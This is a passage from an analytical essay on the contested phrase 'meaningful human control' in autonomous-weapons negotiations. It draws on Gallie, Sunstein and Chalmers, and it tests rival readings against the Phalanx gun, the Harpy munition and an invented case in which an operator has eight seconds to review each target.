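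The distinction doesn't fit every party. Suppose a minister wants operators only because they prevent mistakes, and the sentry drone then makes fewer mistakes than they do. He can offer a conception of control by saying that the drone is under meaningful human control because it does what people want. Or he can say that it is not under such control and that nobody needs such control any more, in which case he agrees with his opponents about what the phrase means but rejects the requirement. Hua took the second position when she agreed that people would struggle to control a learning weapon and replied that control might be unnecessary.

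A dispute over "meaningful human control" is an essential contest only if both sides claim the phrase, accept the same facts and still disagree about whether it applies, because they rank the things that make control valuable differently. Rejecting the requirement is ordinary disagreement, like a dispute between two people who know what a speed limit of 30 means but differ over whether the road needs one. So is a dispute over whether the drone kills 4 civilians or 40, which more trials could settle. Much of the debate on autonomous weapons is not an essential contest, but the disagreement between Crootof and the Robot Arms Control committee is, because both want the phrase in the law and differ over what it must exclude.

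### Whose idea of a human being

Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, rejects an assumption that all these accounts share, that the parties at least agree about what "human" means. He argues that advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons both take for granted an "idealized, rational, rights-holding, masculine individual" from the Western intellectual tradition. People in the places where armies are most likely to use these weapons, many of whom have already lived under drones, have ways of understanding human life that the debate leaves out.

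He also argues that nobody can say what control is for, or when it is meaningful, without some view of what it is to live a human life. The question of who counts as a "meaningful human" therefore comes logically before the question of control.

Shany and Shereshevsky's argument illustrates the worry. They open with Dostoevsky's line that man wants "independent choice", and they explain why choice matters by quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's ideal of the autonomous person as "(part) author of his own life". Williams says that many major philosophical traditions reject any account of being human that leaves out social relations. Someone raised in such a tradition might care less about whether a lone operator is free to hold her fire than about whether the people under the drone have any relationship with those who sent it, or can plead with anyone. That would be a fourth purpose for human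 control, and an operator in a distant control room would do little to serve it.

The example is hypothetical. Williams proposes a research programme, not a rival account of control, because he thinks such accounts should come from the communities themselves. He shows that voices are missing, but not that they would disagree. Governments outside the West do use the phrase. In 2018, Brazil and Chile joined Austria in proposing a binding treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of these weapons. But a delegation does not necessarily speak for the people who live under drones. If Williams is right, the list of purposes is incomplete, and a treaty that reconciled the three familiar purposes might still leave out the people with most at stake.

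### Objections to Gallie

Gallie's label is flattering to the parties in a long dispute because it implies that none of them is confused. Barry Clarke objected in 1979 that people may contest a concept even when nothing in the concept causes the dispute. To show that a concept is contestable, one has to find a conflict of ideas within it. Otherwise the dispute comes from the disputants, and the concept is at most "eccentrically" contested, a word from Clarke's title.

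"Meaningful human control" fits the definition of an essentially contested concept fairly well. Control has to be meaningful for some purpose, and compliance, responsibility and respect are all reasonable candidates. But a state that is good at building autonomous weapons may favour whichever conception permits them, and to that extent the dispute comes from the state's strategic interests rather than from the phrase.

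In a 2002 essay on the rule of law, Waldron took "essential" to mean that there is "contestation at the core, not just at the borderlines" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept*). By this test, the sentry drone is contested at the core, because the supporters of each purpose have a firm answer about it, whereas the operator with 40 seconds to review a target is a borderline case that nobody knows quite how to judge.

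Supporters of all three purposes agree that Crootof's woman with the red light lacks meaningful control, but for different reasons. Some object that she catches no mistakes, others that she gives no thought to the people she kills, and others that it would be unfair to blame her, as Enemark says of predesignated scapegoats, because she could neither understand what the machine was doing nor intervene in it. The phrase therefore seems to have an uncontested core, but agreement on this case doesn't settle how they should judge a weapon that has only one of these faults.

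The claim that such disputes never end is harder to defend. Thirteen years of argument cannot show it, since parties who look irreconcilable in 2026 may settle in 2030. In a 2006 review of the debate over Gallie, David Collier, Fernando Daniel Hidalgo and Andra Olivia Maciuceanu defended his conditions as a framework for analysing disputes. This suggests a more modest use of the conditions, which is to ask how far a dispute resembles the championship without having to prove that it must last for ever. On that approach, the dispute over "meaningful human control" resembles the championship closely among scholars who endorse the phrase, and much less among governments.

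### What could end the dispute

A better definition would only take one side of the dispute, but Gallie thinks arguing can still be useful. He describes a wavering supporter who changes teams after seeing one brilliant performance by another side, because it shows her more clearly something she already valued in her original team's play. Her change of mind is rational, even though the same performance merely impresses other people. Similarly, a military lawyer who has always measured control by civilian deaths might read Orwell's story and realise that she never wanted soldiers to fire at everyone the law lets them kill. Enough such changes of mind could end a dispute, though no single argument compels them.

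Facts could also keep the dispute dormant. Until a weapon outperforms its operators, people who disagree about what human control is for can agree to the same rule, like the two states that wanted thirty seconds of review for different reasons.

A treaty can settle the legal question without settling the moral one. The states that joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines no longer have to decide whether "smart" mines are indiscriminate. But a treaty requires states to be able to reach a decision, and in the CCW a single government can block one.

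Telling the parties that their dispute is essentially contested may not calm them. Gallie hoped that each side would come to see its rivals as permanent and useful critics, and that the arguments would improve. He also considered the possibility that people who lose hope of persuading their opponents will decide to crush them. He replied that people who use reason only while they expect to win were never very committed to it. That is fair as philosophy, but a diplomat who needs the other side to keep negotiating may prefer not to raise the idea.

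### Working with a contested phrase

One weapon can often serve all three purposes, so a designer doesn't have to wait for the parties to agree. The army could test the sentry drone until it rarely mistakes a civilian for a soldier. The army could also train the commander on the drone and record her decisions, so that she can fairly be held responsible for them. And it could give an operator a clear picture of each person in the pass and the power to hold fire.

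Enemark suggests deliberately slowing a weapon's information-processing so that it doesn't overwhelm its operators. He also prefers functions that only a person can perform to a switch that hands them over to the machine, since a crew under pressure will be tempted to flick it. These features make the weapon slower to respond, and a radio link can fail. Those drawbacks may be too serious for a ship's defence against missiles, but such a system fires at objects, so respect for the people targeted matters less. The hard cases are weapons that aim at people and protect lives better when nobody can intervene. Their designers have to choose between the purposes of human control, and the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't settle which to choose.

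Lawyers routinely work with contested terms, as when courts decide whether a punishment is cruel. They adopt a conception and defend it, often with reasons drawn from the legal basis of the rule. Crootof treats meaningful human control as an addition to the rules on targeting, so she interprets it in terms of what those rules protect. Shany and Shereshevsky look to human rights law and to the Martens clause, a treaty provision that appeals to "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies. From these sources they derive a requirement that protects dignity and choice. A government lawyer who reviews a weapon can likewise state which purpose she is applying and where in the law she finds it, so that other states know what to object to.

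States may object strongly to requiring human control so that someone can decline a lawful attack. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance that used the principles of humanity and military necessity to derive a duty to use the least harmful means even against legitimate targets, which could mean capturing an enemy instead of killing him. Shany and Shereshevsky recount that important states and commentators largely rejected it. They think their own argument is safer because nobody disputes that the law permits soldiers to attack but doesn't require them to. But a government can accept that premise and still deny that a machine must have a human with it who is free to refuse.

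## Deliberate openness: a phrase left unfinished for negotiators

Promoters of "meaningful human control" say they left states to finish working out what it requires. Critics who call the phrase vague or ambiguous usually assume that it was a failed attempt to specify those requirements. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, told CCW delegates that the content of the principle "must now be addressed". They explain that its users had until then kept the details open "so as to foster conversation and agreement".

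They treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs collective definition, and they often write just "human control" to mean the same thing. Their own list of matters for negotiation includes some of the critics' questions: what exactly humans should control, how much of that control programmers can supply in advance, and how far present military practice should set the standard. They expect a political decision about where to draw the line, with each party favouring the answer that suits its wider interests.

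### How a placeholder differs from a vague or ambiguous word

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) explicitly uses "meaningful human control" as a "placeholder" for the recognition that some human control is necessary and that its limits need further work.

Suppose a miller agrees to sell a baker flour every month "at a price to be agreed". There is no price until the two of them settle one, so £400 a ton cannot be a borderline case, as it might be if the contract said "at a low price". The words aren't ambiguous either, because the miller has no price in mind that the baker could ask about.

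The remedies also differ. A drafter can fix vagueness by choosing a reasonable line inside the grey area, and ambiguity by finding out what each speaker meant. A phrase left open for negotiators has to be completed by the negotiators themselves. An outsider who wrote £400 into the flour contract would not have clarified it, because only the miller and the baker can fill in that blank.

Some of the phrase's meaning is fixed before any negotiation begins, though. Roff and Moyes start from Article 36's two premises, which rule out both machines without any human control and mere button-pressing.

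### Why "meaningful" and not another word

Article 36 (2016) complains that critics "fixate" on the word "meaningful" and suspects that some diplomats dislike any wording that did not come from a state. It points out that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would leave the same question open, because each is vague until states describe the control they want.

Article 36 still preferred "meaningful", which it found broader. "Appropriate" ties the standard to the context, and "effective" and "sufficient" concern outcomes, but Article 36 wanted a word that comes from an overarching principle. It also liked that "meaningful" suggests human meaning, as opposed to something technical or bureaucratic. A year later it added that "meaningful" arguably brings in concerns about dignity, whereas "sufficient" implies a minimum.

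These reasons undercut the claim that the adjective hardly matters. The sentry drone discussed earlier killed fewer civilians than trained operators did. Its manufacturer could argue that the commander has *effective* control, because the drone reliably does what the army wants. An opponent who thinks a person should decide on each death would find it easier to argue that this control is not *meaningful* than that it is not effective. The word "meaningful" does not settle where to draw the line, but it helps one side of that argument. Article 36 came close to admitting this in 2017, when it said that the choice of terms might help or hinder those who want a boundary in a particular place.

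Governments have treated the choice of wording as important. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, reports that Russia accused the phrase's supporters of politicising the talks, and that the United States wanted to replace "human control" with "responsible governance". Kakko also reproduces a table of rival wordings from the GGE's 2018 report, which lists four verbs, such as "maintaining" and "ensuring", six qualifiers, such as "substantive" and "minimum level of", and eight nouns, such as "supervision", "judgment" and "decision". With "human" before the noun, that makes 192 possible phrases.

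Kakko thinks the rival concepts are essentially the same, since they all refer to the role of the human. But an officer who can only cancel a weapon's strikes supervises it without deciding what it attacks. A rule requiring human supervision would permit that weapon, while a rule requiring human decision might not.

### Agreeing on the words first

The best argument for leaving the phrase open is that it lets negotiations start. Crootof writes that it is often easier to get states to agree first to a progressive but vague principle and work out later what it entails. Her example is the right to life, which states could affirm despite disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. She adds that a flexible term invites weapon designers, activists and philosophers to contribute. Such a term also suits new technology, because it can rule out extreme developments and still adapt to the rest.

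The right to life is a mixed example. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights proclaimed it in 1948, and both governments that execute prisoners and governments that have abolished the death penalty still affirm it. The principle has some force, because no government can openly defend killing its critics. But the later stage that Crootof describes has not produced agreement on capital punishment in more than seventy years.

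The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes people in legal disputes who agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation of it, without agreeing on fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. The two states that wanted thirty seconds of review for different reasons made an agreement of this kind. Sunstein values such agreements because they promote social stability and let people who differ show each other respect.

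Supporters of meaningful human control agree on the abstraction but disagree about particular weapons, such as the Harpy. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, recognises agreements of this kind, on formulations such as "freedom of speech". He considers them crucial to making constitutions, while agreements on particular doctrines and practices are crucial to life under an existing constitution.

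The drafters of a constitution can stop at "freedom of speech" because courts will later decide whether it protects a particular leaflet. CCW negotiators have no such court, so if they stop at "meaningful human control", they will have to reach agreement on particular cases themselves.

Negotiators might even do better to begin with specific rules. Sunstein's lectures on *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who observed that people who differ about the ultimate standard often agree on "secondary ends". By analogy, governments that disagree about what control is for might still agree on a rule for ship defences. Crootof's order, in which the loose rule comes first, has a precedent in the CCW's mine protocol. Its parties later added numbers to the original rule, but armies could lay mines under that rule in the meantime.

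### Filling the empty box

In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the phrase with "constructive ambiguity", which may help to bridge the gap between governments. But they also call the requirement, as it stands, "little more than an empty box", and describe their task as filling a placeholder.

Constructive ambiguity differs from a placeholder. If a ceasefire tells an army to leave "occupied land", one side may take this to mean all the land and the other only part of it. Both can sign because each can tell its own public that it won, and neither wants to ask the other what the words mean. In the flour contract, both parties know that the price is missing and expect to discuss it. Article 36's defence of the phrase covers only a placeholder. If governments endorse the phrase with different readings and nobody raises the difference, it has become constructive ambiguity,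 whatever Article 36 intended.

The Dutch government, for example, held that commanders can exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this too permissive for weapons that loiter over an area in search of targets, because civilians may arrive after the planning ends. A campaigner who wants a person to approve each strike could endorse the same phrase as the Dutch but want nearly the opposite rule.

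Amoroso and Tamburrini give the phrase content by assigning the human three jobs, all of which they require at once. The human must prevent a malfunction from harming protected people, be someone whom the law can hold accountable, and ensure that a moral agent decides about life and death. These jobs match the three purposes of compliance, responsibility and respect. By default, a person would have to choose the targets, with a program at most suggesting them. States could agree on exceptions, such as for Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and might need only a supervisor with a veto.

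This proposal is far more definite than "meaningful human control", and not everyone who accepts the phrase would welcome it. The Dutch would have to abandon their reading or negotiate an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope the exceptions will reduce opposition, but in 2019 they doubted that the CCW would soon negotiate a binding rule, because major military powers, including the United States, opposed one.

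They also want the treaty's preamble to set out the ethical and legal concerns behind the requirement, so that lawyers can use them to interpret the rule. This works when the concerns support the same interpretation. But for a weapon like the sentry drone, which meets one concern better than human operators do and another worse, each side could cite the preamble to support its own interpretation.

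### What governments gain from an open phrase

Diplomats at the GGE have understood human control in different ways, and each understanding makes some policies seem reasonable and others unnecessary. Israel said in 2018 that "Humans are always those who decide, and LAWS are decided upon". On that view, a new rule about human control would add nothing. The United States said in 2021 that these weapons should "effectuate the intent of commanders and operators", which suggests better engineering and testing. Germany, France and Switzerland have treated control mainly as a way to secure compliance with the law, which leaves room for some autonomous weapons under regulation. For the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, control protects human dignity, so greater accuracy could not make up for a lack of control.

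A loose commitment to human control lets all of these governments and groups keep talking without giving up their existing policies. It also hides how little they agree on. If a person's decision to use a weapon is enough to count as human control, every weapon meets the commitment.

Israel's statement is also better evidence that some government holds a view like that of Crootof's State Z than the American delegate's reported remark is, because Israel spoke for itself. Israel did not use the phrase "meaningful human control", and it placed the human decision in the use of the weapon, not in its programming. But its view has much the same practical effect as Z's, because neither would forbid any weapon.

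A government that is developing autonomous weapons has an obvious reason to like this result, because it can support human control in public and keep building the weapons while the phrase remains undefined. States' positions fit this explanation. The states most likely to develop these weapons, among them the United States, Russia and Israel, have mostly resisted binding rules, while many of the states more likely to face the weapons have asked for such rules. Palestine's delegation predicted in 2021 that developers would probably test and use the weapons first in the Global South.

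To the extent that interests drive these positions, the parties are bargaining, and philosophers will not bring them closer to agreement by clarifying the concept. A government that wants to keep its loitering munitions may give them up in exchange for something it values more, or because its rivals give up theirs, but not because somebody has refuted its account of control.

But the pattern doesn't prove bad faith. Russia argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than a human operator. A government that sincerely believed this would both build the weapons and oppose the rule. States without such weapons have interests too, since a strict rule would constrain them little. One way to tell conviction from interest is to compare how a government judges its own weapons and its rivals'. If it calls its own munition controlled because an officer chose to launch it, and calls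 a rival's similar munition uncontrolled, it is not applying any conception of control.

An explanation based on interests also has to account for why the military powers did not adopt the phrase if its openness suits them. The United States called it too narrow in 2015. The likely reason is that "meaningful", though open, favoured the campaigners, who were already proposing what it should mean. "Appropriate" is just as open, but it favours letting the answer depend on each commander's circumstances.

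### When the blank has to be filled

Negotiators can use an unfinished phrase for years to decide what to talk about. In 2014, UNIDIR described "meaningful human control" as an approach to discussion and not a solution. It said that states wanting to base an international norm on the phrase would first need a shared understanding of how people exercise such control in practice.

By this standard, Article 36 can answer the charge that its own phrase was no clearer than the British promise it had criticised. The government presented its promise as a settled policy that the public could rely on, whereas Article 36 was asking states to work out a rule.

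People who must apply a rule need more precision than those who negotiate it, and engineers may need the most. Crootof cites Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, who point out that designers cannot apply the standard unless it is significantly more precise. A lawyer who reviews a weapon needs at least a list of questions, and Article 36 proposed one in 2017. Under its proposal, states would accept a duty to ensure meaningful human control as a broad principle and adopt guidance for reviewers alongside it. A reviewer would ask, for instance, whether a commander can know enough about the area where the weapon may strike, and whether she can switch it off or change its settings once it is active. A weapon that attacks a broad class of objects might be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow target profile.

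Article 36 acknowledges that this guidance draws no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control, but the guidance does replace one large open question with several smaller ones that are easier to argue about. A reviewer who approved the swarm that searches fifty square kilometres would have to say what its commander could know about that area, and other governments could challenge the answer if they saw it. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that a treaty might oblige states to tell each other which weapons they want to exempt from the default rule, and on what grounds.

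Without such a duty, each state decides for itself what the phrase means. Article 36 argued in 2016 that national reviews cannot then be relied on, because the weapons under review may change the standard used to judge them. The law requires a human judgement on each attack, and an army with more autonomous weapons has a reason to count ever larger operations as one attack. Its lawyers could approve a swarm on that basis, and the swarm would be in service before negotiators had agreed what "meaningful" means.

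## Removing the phrase: three weapons cases sorted by kind of disagreement

Two governments that disagree about a weapon can find out what divides them by arguing about it without the phrase "meaningful human control". David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls this the method of elimination. He introduces it with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so as to keep the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved have nothing left to argue about once they say which meaning they intend. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of a word.

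To test for this, the parties stop using the word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of that dispute if agreeing on it would lead reasonable people to agree on the original one. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet but agree about its size and orbit will struggle to find such a sentence. People who argue about whether a defendant is a murderer can easily find one, such as "He held the knife".

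This test separates verbal disputes from others, but drafters need finer distinctions. Chalmers counts a quarrel over whether a man is tall as verbal if both people know his height. By that standard, a quarrel over whether 40 seconds of review is enough could look the same as a quarrel in which one side means the pilot and the other means the staff officer. A drafter settles one with a number and the other by naming a person. So the procedure needs some extra steps:

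1. **Agree the facts.** Both sides write down what the weapon does, what each person did and how often the weapon errs. If they now agree about the weapon, the dispute was factual.
2. **Forbid the phrase.** Each side completes the sentence "The law should allow this attack only if a person...", without "meaningful", "control" or substitutes such as "judgment" and "in the loop". If a side cannot do this, it may not have decided what it wants. If its sentence doesn't settle the case, as "individual attacks" did not for the swarm, the trouble may be open texture.
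3. **Fix one sense.** For the sake of argument, both sides adopt the same person, object, means and time. If that ends the dispute, the trouble was ambiguity or a missing part.
4. **Fix a number.** Both sides accept a figure for seconds, hours or square kilometres. If that ends the dispute, the trouble was vagueness.
5. **See what is still disputed.** Each side gives its reasons, and both imagine different facts, such as a weapon that errs less often than its operators. If they still disagree because they rank the reasons differently, they disagree about what human control is for.

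The contradiction test relied on how a sentence sounds to listeners. This procedure applies to two particular parties and one weapon, and its result may not hold for anyone else. Chalmers similarly notes that a dispute over one sentence about free will can be verbal between two philosophers and substantive between two others.

### Why people argue about words

A dispute that ends once the speakers stop using the disputed word may still have been worth having. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) explain why in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. They call a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation when the speakers use a word in competing ways and thereby argue, often without noticing, about how people ought to use it. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie agree about how a chilli tastes, but Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't. The word affects what happens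 to the chilli because cooks who agree that a dish is spicy tend to stop adding spice.

Their example of waterboarding has higher stakes. One speaker calls it torture, following a United Nations definition that covers severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. Another denies this, following a former practice of the US Justice Department, which counted an act as torture only if it caused pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or lasting damage to a significant body function. Each may be right by his own definition, but they still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

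Disputes about meaningful human control can work the same way. If a treaty forbids attacks without it, whoever decides how to use the phrase also decides which weapons are lawful. Chalmers accepts that the parties cannot set aside a verbal question when a law or contract depends on it. They can use the method to find out what they want the words to achieve, then return to the wording.

However, Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiations, or arguments about how a word should be used, are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. A delegate might insist on a usage only because it matches his army's manuals. Two delegates who use the phrase identically might still disagree about whether a machine may kill. The procedure therefore has to include asking delegates for their reasons as well as their definitions.

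### A ship's gun in automatic mode

The Phalanx is a gun that many navies use to defend ships against planes and missiles. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, quotes the US Navy's description of it as able to search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a threat by itself, and then assess whether it has destroyed the threat. He also cites a count of at least thirty countries with similar human-supervised systems, meant to defend against attacks too fast for people to respond to.

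The rest of the example is invented. A missile approaches a ship at 300 metres per second, and the gun detects it six kilometres away, which leaves 20 seconds before impact. An hour earlier, the captain checked that the surrounding sea and air were clear of civilians and put the gun into automatic mode. She can switch it off. A campaigner says she has no meaningful human control over the shot, and a naval officer says she does.

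The campaigner and the officer agree on the facts. Without the phrase, the campaigner says that a person must decide to fire at each object. The officer says that a person must have switched the gun on, knowing what it will fire at, and must be able to switch it off. They now adopt the officer's sense for this case, and the campaigner considers whether the law should forbid the captain to defend her ship this way. She may well decide that it should not. Even Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose default rule is strict, might accept a supervisor with a veto for a system that shoots down rockets. If the campaigner agrees with them, she was thinking of weapons that go out and look for targets, and much of the quarrel arose because the phrase doesn't specify the kind of weapon.

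The two may still disagree about how long the captain can leave the gun on before checking the area again, and that part of their dispute comes from vagueness. If he wants four hours and she wants one, they can settle on two.

Some evidence suggests that real parties would reach this point. The Just Security analysts said that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was generally concerned with future systems. They concluded that a definition that rules out many weapons long used without controversy must miss what is new about autonomy.

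But the Phalanx also fires at planes. If the plane has a crew, someone who thinks a person must decide on every death has an objection that did not apply to the missile. Two people who agreed about the missile may disagree about the plane, even though the gun, the mode and the captain are the same.

### A radar-hunting munition over a wide area

With the Harpy, even the facts are in dispute. Saxon quotes promotional material in which the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, said the munition "operates autonomously" and "loiters for many hours", detecting and attacking radars that are emitting. The material also described deploying several Harpies together to destroy radars over a wide area. On this account, the last human decision is to launch. But in June 2015 the company told Saxon by email that a person always takes part when the weapon acquires a target, and that its current systems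 had no such loitering mode.

Someone who relies on the brochure and someone who relies on the email may disagree about the Harpy even if they want the same law. They need evidence about the weapon, not a better definition of human control.

Suppose the brochure is right, and a commander releases one Harpy over 900 square kilometres for six hours (both numbers are invented). Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can have meaningful human control over weapons of this general kind, provided they limit the place, time and type of target and understand the weapon's weaknesses. He accepts that such a weapon may be "utterly outside of human control" while it operates. Human Rights Watch, as Wood quotes it, wants people to control individual attacks, not only whole operations.

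Chalmers has a version of elimination for disputes like this one, which he calls the subscript gambit. The parties drop the disputed term and give each side's meaning its own label:

- *Control₁*: a person who understands the weapon has set limits on where, when and against what it operates.
- *Control₂*: a person decides on each strike at the time.

Both sides can agree that a careful commander of the Harpy has control₁ and lacks control₂, so there is little point in asking which kind of control is "really" meaningful human control. But Wood thinks the law should accept control₁, and Human Rights Watch thinks it should require control₂, so the dispute was not merely verbal.

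Wood defends control₁ by describing an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machines. Its user can keep it away from farmland, or release it only at night when the farmers are at home. He points out that a grenade cannot distinguish between targets either, so a soldier who throws one into a building has to think beforehand about who may be inside. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that the decision to use force should rest with people because they have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply principles and experience to particular situations. The Harpy's commander cannot exercise that judgment about a radar that the enemy parks beside a clinic in the fifth hour.

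Tighter limits might settle some of the disagreement. If the commander cuts the area to 25 square kilometres and the time to thirty minutes, the area multiplied by the hours falls from 5,400 to 12.5. A critic who worries about civilians may then accept the weapon, at least over empty desert. If so, her dispute with the commander was partly about vague limits. Another critic may reject the Harpy however tight the limits, even for one minute over one square kilometre, because nobody would consider the radar's crew before the weapon killed them.

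Open texture is unlikely to explain any of this, because the Harpy was already in use when Article 36 published *Killer Robots* in April 2013. Saxon notes that Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert, listed the Harpy among existing robotic weapons in a report that same month.

### A few seconds for each target

In this invented case, software uses camera images and phone records to nominate people in a town as targets. A trained operator has eight seconds to approve or reject each nomination. Of 1,000 nominations, 100 are wrong, and she catches 10 of them. With five minutes per nomination she would catch 80, but the work would take more than 83 hours instead of about two and a quarter.

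The army's lawyer says the operator has meaningful human control, and cites fighter pilots who fire beyond visual range and, according to Just Security, may have only seconds to decide. A critic says she is pressing a button because a computer prompts her to. Roff and Moyes do not count that as substantive control if she does it without awareness.

Without the phrase, the lawyer says that a trained person must approve each target before the weapon fires. The critic agrees but adds that the person must understand why it is a target. They already have the same person, object, means and time in mind, so fixing the sense of the phrase removes almost none of their disagreement, which is about how much the operator has to know.

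The pilot's case only weakly supports the lawyer's argument. The same analysts also require operators to have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that an attack is lawful. A pilot may have that information within seconds if the sensors show an enemy fighter in a known battle. The operator has to work out from a picture and some phone records whether a man is a soldier, which could easily take longer than eight seconds.

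If both sides want review only because it prevents mistakes, they can bargain over how many seconds each review should take. At ninety seconds each, 1,000 reviews would take one operator 25 hours, or three operators a little over eight. In that case, the dispute was about vagueness and the cost of more staff.

Next, suppose a better version of the software makes one mistake in 1,000 and operators never catch it. As with the sentry drone, the critic has a reason to keep the review only if he wants a person to judge each killing, and in that case he still thinks eight seconds is too short. The better software reveals that the two sides disagree about what the review is for. They could overlook this while the mistakes gave them both a reason to ask for more time.

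The results for the three weapons are as follows:

| | Ship's gun | Harpy | Operator with eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing the facts removes** | little, since both sides know how the gun works | any dispute over whether a person picks the targets | any dispute over how often the software and the operator err |
| **Forbidding the phrase removes** | the argument over whether the captain "has control" | the argument over which kind of control deserves the name | the argument over whether approval alone deserves the name |
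| **Fixing one sense removes** | most of the dispute, if the campaigner accepts an exception for missiles | confusion about what the commander controls | almost nothing |
| **Fixing a number removes** | the dispute over how long the gun may stay on | the dispute over area and hours, for a critic worried about civilians | the dispute over seconds, if review is only for catching mistakes |
| **What may remain** | whether the gun may fire at planes with crews | whether limits set before launch are enough when people may die | whether a person must judge each killing when the software rarely errs |

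### "Appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control"

Heather Roff, who developed the phrase with Moyes after he coined it, thinks that it and the American wording are "essentially saying the same thing". She makes the claim in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), recalling a paper she had written for the CCW's review conference in December 2016. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* gives its title as *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?*

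Roff has two main reasons. The US Law of War Manual places the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm on people, not weapons, and she finds the same idea in meaningful human control. She also argues that these duties fit the American military's notions of positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised instructions, and negative control, which prevents unauthorised use. She thinks human control consists of rules and processes that people create before, during and after a war. In her view it has never meant physical control of a weapon, which nobody has once the weapon is in flight.

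Testing the claim requires both sides to give up "control" and "judgment" as well as the two adjectives. Roff can then say that somebody with proper authority must decide to use the weapon, delegate tasks only where the rules permit, and follow the law. The American directive, as Wood quotes it, requires weapons that trained operators can readily understand, that show their status, and that have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The two requirements are not identical, but it is hard to see what a supporter of one would reject in the other. Roff also says that both standards could permit an imagined autonomous combat aircraft that flies to set coordinates, assesses threats, chooses a missile, fires it and returns home. The dispute between Roff and the American government therefore looks largely verbal.

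Human Rights Watch would reject the aircraft if nobody decided on the particular shot. It would still disagree with the American government if both phrases were removed. Even Roff's own earlier work causes some difficulty, because the rule that she and Moyes proposed in 2016 required a human legal judgement on each attack. A commander who thought it appropriate to let a drone make several attacks in turn could satisfy the American wording and still break that rule.

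Roff would reply that people who ask for direct control over each strike have misunderstood the concept. She helped create it, so she has some authority over what it originally meant. Chalmers considers a squirrel dispute in which both people defer to their community's use of "go round". One of them is then wrong about the phrase, but correcting the mistake adds no new information about the man or the squirrel. In the same way, Human Rights Watch could concede the phrase "meaningful human control" to Roff and ask for the same law in other words. Roff also says that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table. If so, its original meaning probably had too little content to show that later users got it wrong.

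Article 36's *Evaluating human control* (2013) refers to a duty of "'meaningful' or 'appropriate' human control", which suggests that the group thought little depended on the adjective there. But both phrases use the noun "control", and the sensor-fused munition case showed that a commander can have judgment without control. The passage therefore doesn't support treating "judgment" and "control" as equivalent.

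### A ban under another name

Wood objects that some readings of meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise". They seem to set a condition for using autonomous weapons, but no autonomous weapon could meet it. The reasoning is short:

1. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.
2. The law should allow a strike only if a person intervenes in selecting or engaging that target.
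3. So the law should allow no strike that a weapon carries out autonomously.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion may cover more than campaigners intend. Wood points out that requiring control over individual attacks would rule out existing anti-missile defences, many of which don't need a person to approve or supervise each engagement. It might also rule out ordinary munitions that release several warheads, if each warhead's strike counts as an attack. He adds that in the law of war "attack" can mean a larger concerted effort.

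However, a ban is only disguised if its supporters conceal it or fail to notice it, and Wood himself quotes Human Rights Watch saying openly that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee meaningful human control. His complaint is fairer against somebody who presents control over individual attacks as a compromise that leaves room for autonomous weapons. Forbidding the phrase exposes the problem, because she then has to apply the sentence she uses instead to the ship's gun, and either accept that the gun is unlawful or write an exception for it.

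Showing that a requirement amounts to a ban doesn't show that it is a bad requirement. So Wood has to argue that some autonomous weapons should be lawful, and he does so by showing how a careful commander can limit them. His opponents can object that if any careful commander can meet the requirement as he reads it, it may forbid little beyond the carelessness that the laws of war already forbid. But Wood also assumes that people keep ultimate control over a weapon's program, which he says rules out weapons that can keep learning in use.

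### Where the procedure can mislead

The parties may misreport their reasons. A government might say that it wants operators to catch mistakes when it really wants to slow down a rival's weapons. A partial check is to ask whether it would still object if trials showed that the rival's weapon made fewer mistakes than its operators. If it would, preventing mistakes is not its only reason. But the government can refuse to answer hypothetical questions, or it can keep challenging the trials, so that a dispute about interests or values looks like one about facts.

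Misreporting can also be unintentional. Plunkett and Sundell say that we shouldn't expect ordinary speakers to have reliable intuitions about whether they share a concept or are competing over which concept to use, so a delegate who sincerely says that everybody means the same thing by "control" may be wrong.

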